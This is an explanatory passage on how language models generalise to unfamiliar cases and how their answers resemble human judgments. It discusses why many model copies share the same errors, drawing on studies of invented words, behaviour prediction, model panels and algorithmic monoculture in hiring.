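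After ordinary training, the networks did so 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 random starts. Reizinger and colleagues trained another network with extra examples that rewarded equal numbers after an impossible beginning, and another with examples that rewarded unequal numbers. All three kinds of network reached the same minimal test loss but completed the impossible beginnings very differently.

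The test could not distinguish them because the average loss weights each string by how often it occurs. A string that never occurs has zero weight, so how a network handles it cannot affect the score.

Cases that are rare but possible, like today's dispute, have almost the same problem. Suppose one question in a million is of a certain kind, and people answer yes to such questions 90% of the time. A model that says yes to them only 10% of the time, but matches people perfectly on everything else, has an average loss less than 0.000002 above the minimum. Reizinger and colleagues proved a related result for prompts that contain examples to learn from. For any allowed difference in loss, however small, there is a model within that difference of the original that gives a different answer once the prompt is long enough.

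These results show that such models exist, but the researchers deliberately produced two of theirs, which leaves open whether ordinary training would lead to the same variety. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) examined 270 small networks that judged sequences of brackets, all with at least 99% accuracy on familiar kinds of sequence. On unfamiliar kinds, 66 networks consistently based their answers on whether the numbers of opening and closing brackets were equal. Another 18 based theirs on how the sequence began. Others came close to checking whether the brackets were properly nested.

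Which rule a network learned depended partly on its design and training. Of the 66 networks that counted brackets, 61 had one layer, none had two and five had three. A training setting that keeps the numbers inside a network small also made a large difference. So a developer who knew about these effects could partly predict how a network would extend what it had learned, but could not do so from the accuracy score alone.

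Luck mattered more in *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), where networks learned to add numbers of up to 16 digits and also practised a related task with up to 32. The researchers used the same training data and changed only the random starting values. Accuracy was stable up to 16 digits, varied widely between networks from 17 to 32, and was low beyond 32.

All these networks are tiny compared with a commercial language model, which is trained on much broader text, so fewer cases are truly new to it. Failures like these are therefore less likely on any given question, but it is also harder to know which questions are new. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) argues that some tests described as using unfamiliar material stay close to the models' training data. A good result on such a test may show only that a model can handle small changes.

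### Invented words

Researchers can make sure a case is unfamiliar by using invented words. In *Pseudowords as probes*, Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026) gave five language models two tests that Italian speakers had already taken. In the first, 60 people saw a real word with two invented ones and chose the invented word that seemed closer in meaning. For "alcolismo" (alcoholism), the options might be "enfi" and "mavinchi". In the second, another 60 people saw an invented word and chose between two real ones.

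People often disagreed, but the averages from two random halves of the participants still correlated at 0.85 in the first test and 0.90 in the second. The reported spread of choices implies that a typical question split people about 71% to 29%. Always choosing the majority's option would therefore match an individual's choice about 71% of the time, while two random people would agree about 59% of the time.

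Chen and colleagues ran each model three times, took the option it chose most often, and compared that option with each person's choice. They also tested fastText, an older and much simpler program that represents a word by the short letter sequences in it.

| Agreement with individual people | Two invented options | Two real options |
|---|---|---|
| Always the majority's choice (approximate) | 71% | 71% |
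| Another random person (approximate) | 59% | 59% |
| fastText | 66.3% | 58.1% |
| Language models, lowest to highest | 48.5–58.8% | 44.3–59.7% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

The best model in each column agreed with people about as often as another person would. As with distances, that is a low standard when people disagree. With two invented options, only the Italian-trained model Minerva did reliably better than guessing. Asking the models to answer as native Italian speakers did not help.

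The comparison with fastText is somewhat unfair, because the original researchers had used fastText to choose the options. The models, which include GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, are now old, and each test had only 50 questions. Still, most of the models did better on the second test, where the options were real words, so a researcher who ran only that test would have overestimated how well they handle unfamiliar forms.

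The models were also surprisingly inconsistent, given that most ran at settings meant to minimise variation. All three runs agreed on between 16% and 60% of the questions, depending on the model, test and prompt. Three coin flips would all agree 25% of the time. Models give a narrow spread of answers to familiar questions, but they did not do so here. Chen and colleagues scored the majority answer from three runs, so a company that asks only once would get a less reliable answer than the ones they scored.

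Wilson and Frank (2026), in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, tested how people and models extend a new verb from active to passive sentences. People learned from examples which nouns go before and after the verb in active sentences like "The ___ has always blorked the ___". They then had to place the same nouns in passive sentences like "The ___ has always been blorked by the ___", which they had never seen with this verb. Wilson and Frank trained several small models on the same kind of active sentences and tested them in a similar way.

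In the first experiment, the things that blorked were white and the things they blorked were red, which fits no English verb. In the second, buildings blorked vehicles, which fits a few uncommon uses of verbs like "shelter". Human participants placed the nouns about as accurately in passive sentences as in active ones, while every model did worse in the passive. In the third experiment, people blorked drinks, as if the verb meant "sip". Several models did as well in the passive as in the active, but others, including GPT-2, still did worse in the passive. Wilson and Frank did not test human participants on this version, because participants had already managed the harder ones.

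The results suggest that these models extended the new verb by treating it like a verb they already knew, while people could rely on grammar alone. If the researchers had tested only the drinking version, some models would have looked humanlike, because treating the new verb like a familiar one works in that version but not in the other two.

The largest of these models had 2.8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to current commercial models. Wilson and Frank excluded 16 of the 56 people in the first experiment and 22 of the 62 in the second, mostly for not learning the active sentences well enough. They therefore compared the models with people who had learned the examples. This is the right group for studying how learners extend the examples, but it does not represent everyone.

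### Tests that come closer to the new case

A company could better judge how a model will handle a new dispute by leaving whole kinds of case out of the material it uses to choose or train the model, then testing it on them. Leaving out random questions is less useful, because similar ones remain. *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) makes this distinction by leaving out different parts of a numerical range. A network only has to interpolate when the missing values are scattered or in the middle, but it has to extrapolate when they are the highest or lowest.

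The equivalent with human data is to leave out entire studies. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues collected 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments and trained models on individual answers. On studies left out of training, the best model's predictions were 36% more aligned with the distributions of people's answers.

Testing many kinds of case can give a rough guarantee about a new one. Suppose the company compares its finished model with people on one dispute from each of 19 kinds, and the new dispute is of a twentieth kind. If all 20 kinds are like random draws from the same pool, each is equally likely to produce the largest gap between the model and people, so the chance that the new dispute does is one in 20. The guarantee depends on that assumption, which fails if the new dispute reached the company because something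 about it was unusual.

Another useful test is whether the model's answers change as people's do when one detail of a case changes. Any error that is the same in both versions of the case cancels out. The test also exposes models that match averages for the wrong reasons, as when some of Xiao and colleagues' changes moved the models' answers in the opposite direction from people's. Combined changes are harder for models to predict, and a new dispute often combines familiar details in an unfamiliar way. *The AI interviewer* describes a set of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one change depends on another.

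In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) tested separately how well language models predict averages, changes and individuals. They used two field trials that had promoted COVID-19 vaccination, one in Sweden and one in rural Ghana. Without any data from the trials, some open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters mispredicted vaccination rates by as much as 75 percentage points. After training on a fifth of each trial, the models predicted more than 80% of the rates in the remaining groups to within sampling error.

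The trained models predicted the effects of the treatments less accurately. In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 points among the participants held out for testing, but by only 1.6 points in the fifth of the trial used for training. The models trained on that fifth predicted 1.6 to 2.8 points, reproducing the result in their training sample, including its chance error. Across all five Swedish treatments, their typical error was 2.3 to 3.0 points, while predicting no effect gave an error of 2.3. Sampling noise alone could have produced an error of up to 3.5 points, so the trial was too small to show whether the models had learned anything about the treatments.

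Predicting individuals was also a separate skill. In Sweden, where participants had answered questions about their attitudes to vaccines, the same models' squared errors were 15% to 17% smaller than if they had predicted the group's rate for everyone. An ordinary regression on four attitude questions did equally well. In Ghana, where participants had not answered such questions, the models had almost no success predicting individuals. Even a good score for predicting individuals is weak evidence that a model can predict treatment effects, because an effect of 5 points changes that score by only about 0.002.

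If a model predicts the same answer for everyone, testing it against individuals adds little, because its score then depends only on how far that answer is from the average. To learn more, researchers have to give the model information about each person, or compare its pattern of answers across several questions with each person's pattern. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a study in which "digital twins", models built to imitate particular people, did not yet reproduce those people's views.

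## What follows when many copies give the same answer

A model that always gives the average answer may resemble nobody in the group, but it can still be more accurate than the people in it. But a company that deploys such a model runs many copies at once, and the copies' mistakes don't cancel out as different people's often do.

### Why an average can beat the people behind it

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 60, and half of a group says 20 while the other half says 80. The squared errors are 1,600 and 400, so the average individual squared error is 1,000. The group's mean of 50 has a squared error of only 100. The difference, 900, is exactly the variance of the answers. Page, in *Leveraging Diversity*, calls the general rule the diversity prediction theorem:

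squared error of the mean = average individual squared error − variance of the answers

Page illustrates it with Galton's data from a contest to guess the weight of a steer. The average squared error of the individual guesses was 2,956.0 and the variance of the guesses was 2,955.4, so the squared error of the mean guess was 0.6. A typical guess was off by about 54 pounds, and the mean was off by less than one.

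The theorem holds for any set of answers and any correct value. On the question above, a model that always answers 50 is off by 10, while the people are off by 20 or 40, so the model is closer than everyone in the group. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the model will be closer than every person. If the correct answer were 75, the people who said 80 would be closer than the model, although the model's squared error would still be lower than the group's average squared error.

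The advantage also depends on measuring squared error. According to an entry on the forum LessWrong, the average answer does worse than a random person's under some scoring rules. For example, if the truth is 75 and only answers within 10 points of it count as correct, half the people are correct and the model is not.

### The same miss in every copy

Suppose inspectors rate the danger of a crack in a bridge and close the bridge if their rating is above 55. The correct rating is 60, so they should close it. Half of the inspectors rate it 80 and would close the bridge. Every copy of the model rates it 50, so none would. Each copy's rating is closer to the correct rating than any inspector's, but all the copies make the wrong decision.

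Identical copies of a model are either all correct or all wrong about a given case. If the correct rating were 50, for example, all the copies would be correct, while half of the inspectors would close a safe bridge.

This matters most when one dissenting answer is enough to prevent harm. If ten randomly chosen inspectors look at the crack and any one of them can close the bridge, there is a 99.9% chance that someone will, compared with zero for ten copies of the model.

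### How much another copy adds

Averaging several answers reduces error only to the extent that the errors differ. If each answer's error has a variance of σ², and the errors of any two answers have a correlation of ρ, then the average of n answers has an error variance of

σ²[(1 − ρ)/n + ρ]

The term divided by n shrinks as the number of answers grows, but σ²ρ stays the same. The table shows the standard deviation of the average's error when σ is 20.

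| Number of answers | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 13.6 | 19.1 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 12.7 | 19.0 |
| No limit | 0 | 12.6 | 19.0 |

For copies of one model, ρ can be very high. It was above 0.9 for the leading models that estimated survey results, so averaging two runs barely improved their estimates.

The formula covers only errors that vary around zero. If every answer is too low by the same amount, averaging more answers does not reduce that bias. Steyvers and Miller, in *Cognition and Collective Intelligence*, make the same point about biases shared by a group of people.

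Another way to express the result is as the number of independent answers that would give an equally accurate average:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a ρ of 0.9, 100 answers are worth about 1.1 independent ones.

People's errors can become correlated too. *Incentives, Information, and Emergent Collective Accuracy* (Hong, Page and Riolo, 2012) simulated people who each predicted an outcome from a few pieces of information. Those who used the same information made the same predictions. When people could copy the methods of more successful neighbours, the majority's predictions became less accurate.

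### Whether using different models helps

A company could ask models from several developers instead of many copies of one. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families. The models answered questions that 100 people had already answered, such as whether one sentence follows from another. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the one most people chose.

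On the main dataset, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so nine models were worth 2.2 independent ones. Some correlation is unavoidable because certain items are hard for everyone, but people's errors were less correlated. Ten labels drawn at random from people's answers were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset, which implies correlations of about 0.08 to 0.16.

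Other researchers have found similar numbers with larger or different panels. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used the same kinds of items as Kohli. *SynthAVE* (2026) used models to check product labels for online shops, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined model judges on several datasets.

| Comparison | Judges | Independent judges they are worth |
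|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models | 2.2–2.5 |
| Li and colleagues | 32 models | 2.0–2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 configurations | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 models | 3.5 |

Adding a second model is still better than adding a second copy of the same model. Two models with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones, while two copies with a correlation of 0.94 are equivalent to 1.03. The panel in *SynthAVE* outperformed each of its members. Kohli's panel did no better than its best member, but identifying that member would require knowing the right answers.

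Choosing models from different developers is not enough to make their errors independent. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most similar pairs consisted of models from different developers, and a panel with the best model from each family was equivalent to only 1.9 independent models. Li and colleagues had more success choosing models by how much their errors overlapped. In panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the most accurate models with less accurate but less similar ones made the panel more diverse and slightly more accurate.

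Li and colleagues also tested distribution match, or how well a panel's votes reproduced the full spread of people's labels. The votes of all 32 models came about as close to that spread as the labels of 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people, depending on the task. The researchers estimated that adding more models of the same kind would never raise that number above 4.

As models improve, their remaining errors may become more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may occur because some wrong answers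 are more tempting than others, which would also make people agree.

High correlations between forecasters' errors can be misleading when the correct answer is yes or no. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast 568 events and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Each error was the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. But if two forecasters independently gave random probabilities near 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, for events that happen half the time, their errors would have a correlation of 0.96, because both would miss each outcome by about 50 percentage points in the same direction. A better sign of a shared fault is that all three models overestimated how likely events were to happen, by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points.

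### Choices with no wrong answer

Models can agree even on questions where any answer will do, and hard questions and tempting wrong answers can't explain that agreement. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, gave 105 models 96 short prompts such as "Name a tree", eight times each, and asked for one word. For the tree prompt, 95% of the answers were "oak". When the prompt was just "Pick a word", 46% were "serendipity".

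For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the models with American students who had listed examples around 2004. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers but only 36% of the students' first responses. The tasks weren't identical, since the students listed as many examples as they could, while the models gave one word.

Some of the models' narrowness comes from each model repeating itself, so Parikh also gave each model a single vote, for its most frequent answer. In the 14 categories with full human data, the most common answer then took 75% of the models' votes, compared with 34% of people's. The models' most common answer matched people's in only five of those categories, so the models had not simply settled on the typical human choice.

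Models that avoided the favourite often agreed on the second choice. Of the condiment answers other than "ketchup", 91% were "mustard". Some common human answers were almost absent from the models' answers. "Orange" was the first fruit that came to mind for 14% of the students, but only three of 828 model answers were "orange".

The models' training helps explain the agreement. In one open model, the share of answers that matched the other models' favourite rose from 23% before tuning to 54% after training on example answers, and later stages changed it little. Before tuning, that model already rated the eventual favourite above the other popular answers in most categories. Learning from similar text may therefore lead different models to favour similar answers, and tuning then makes them give those answers more consistently.

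### Copies that start with different answers

Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, tested whether giving each copy a different starting view restores variety. The study used 100 groups of people who had discussed a logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to test a rule about letters and numbers. For each human group, Shao created a group of copies of one DeepSeek model. Each copy started with the answer one participant had given before the discussion, and then the copies discussed the puzzle.

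In the 45 groups where every person had spoken, 51% of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85% for the copies in ordinary chat mode and 96% in reasoning mode, where the model works through a problem before replying. Shao chose this subset after seeing the results, because silent participants had made human agreement look rarer than it was. A different correction, using the answers people submitted, gave almost the same gaps.

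Agreement among the copies was a poor indicator of accuracy. Shao ran the copies again on a version of the puzzle that kept the same logic but put words such as "maple" and "lantern" on the cards. The table shows how often all 100 groups of copies agreed on a right or a wrong answer.

| Mode and version | Agreed on the right answer | Agreed on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, original | 54% | 32% |
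| Chat, reworded | 37% | 43% |
| Reasoning, original | 84% | 12% |
| Reasoning, reworded | 25% | 74% |

In reasoning mode, the copies agreed almost every time on both versions, but their shared answers were mostly right on the original puzzle and mostly wrong on the changed version. The original is famous and probably appeared in the model's training text. Someone who had tested the copies only on that puzzle could have taken their agreement as a sign that their answers were right.

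When Shao hid the other copies' messages on the original puzzle, agreement in chat mode fell from 87% to 31%, so most of it came from the discussion. In reasoning mode, agreement fell only from 100% to 91%, because most copies abandoned their assigned answers and solved the puzzle the same way on their own.

The pattern may not hold for questions of opinion. In a small trial with five groups discussing the ethics of using AI in hiring, the copies held their assigned opinions more firmly than people did. Shao didn't mix different models within a group, so the results don't show whether doing so would preserve more disagreement.

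### When everyone relies on the same system

Algorithmic monoculture is the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers. A common worry is that a rare failure would affect all of them at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can do harm even without such a failure, and even when the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

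In their main model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked available candidate on its list. Each firm can either make its own list or use a more accurate algorithm, which would give both firms the same list.

An invented case with three candidates, only one of them good, shows how the harm arises. A firm's own list ranks the good candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. The algorithm ranks the good candidate first 70% of the time, second 15% and third 15%.

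If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two candidates, so one of them gets the good candidate 85% of the time. If both use their own lists, the firm that chooses first succeeds 60% of the time. When it fails, the other firm has a 70% chance, because one weak candidate is gone. One of them therefore gets the good candidate 88% of the time (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7).

The table shows one firm's chance of hiring the good candidate, depending on what both firms do.

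| | Rival uses the algorithm | Rival uses its own list |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the algorithm | 42.5% | 50.5% |
| Firm uses its own list | 40.5% | 44.0% |

A firm improves its chances by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both firms use it, each has a 42.5% chance, compared with 44% if both had used their own lists.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that two rival firms will both choose even though they would do better without it. Their proof assumes two conditions. First, when two equally accurate lists have different candidates at the top, the first choice on a list must on average be better than the second. Second, a firm that picks a candidate second must do better when its rival's list is less accurate.

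The loss from sharing a list may be small; in one example it was about 4%. Under some assumptions about how lists go wrong, sharing does no harm or even helps. A good enough algorithm also makes up for the lack of variety. If the algorithm in the invented case put the good candidate first 80% of the time, and second or third 10% of the time each, the firms would together succeed 90% of the time by sharing it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) set a limit on the possible loss in a similar hiring market and concluded that monoculture did not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there.

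Measuring only overall welfare can miss what happens to individuals. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that used language models to rank real résumés for the same job, with each firm interviewing the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model, they would all interview the same quarter and reject the other 75%. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuited to the job.

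In a second simulation, where each firm could hire only one person, applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better when all the firms used the same model, because the applicants it favoured had more offers to choose from. The firms hired the best people when they used the latest models from different companies, even though those models' mistakes were more alike than those of randomly chosen models.

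People who consult the same models could also start to make the same mistakes. Spiro looked for this in 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The forecasts moved towards the answers that models gave, but they also moved towards the truth, which was enough to explain the shift. The study was too small to rule out that the models influenced the forecasts. Its forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had less reason than most people to rely on them.

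### Finding and correcting a shared fault

Uniform behaviour is easier to test and correct, an advantage the hiring models leave out. To learn how 100 bridge inspectors judge a certain kind of crack, someone has to test all 100, and retraining one doesn't change how the others judge. Testing one copy of a model shows roughly what every copy will do. If the copies always rate such cracks 10 points too low, adding 10 to their answers corrects all of them.

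Correcting the models' error works only if the error is consistent across similar cases. A company could correct the models' answers about the cottage and the amber in the ownership study once it knew people's answers, but it couldn't use either correction to work out what to do about a new kind of dispute.

The benefit also depends on how soon someone finds and corrects the fault. Suppose a kind of case comes up 1,000 times and human judges divide evenly on it, so 500 of their decisions are wrong. A model that gets every such case wrong until someone corrects it, and every one right afterwards, makes fewer mistakes than the judges only if the correction comes before the 500th case.

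Disagreement can help people find a fault sooner. When Kohli's nine models all agreed, they matched the human majority 91% of the time, compared with 63% when at least one differed, so a split among different models was a useful warning. Copies that nearly always agree rarely provide that warning. If a customer appeals a decision and the company runs the same model again, the second answer will probably repeat the first, and the company may mistake the repetition for confirmation. To find the fault, the company would have to compare the model's decisions with answers from people or from a model that makes different mistakes.
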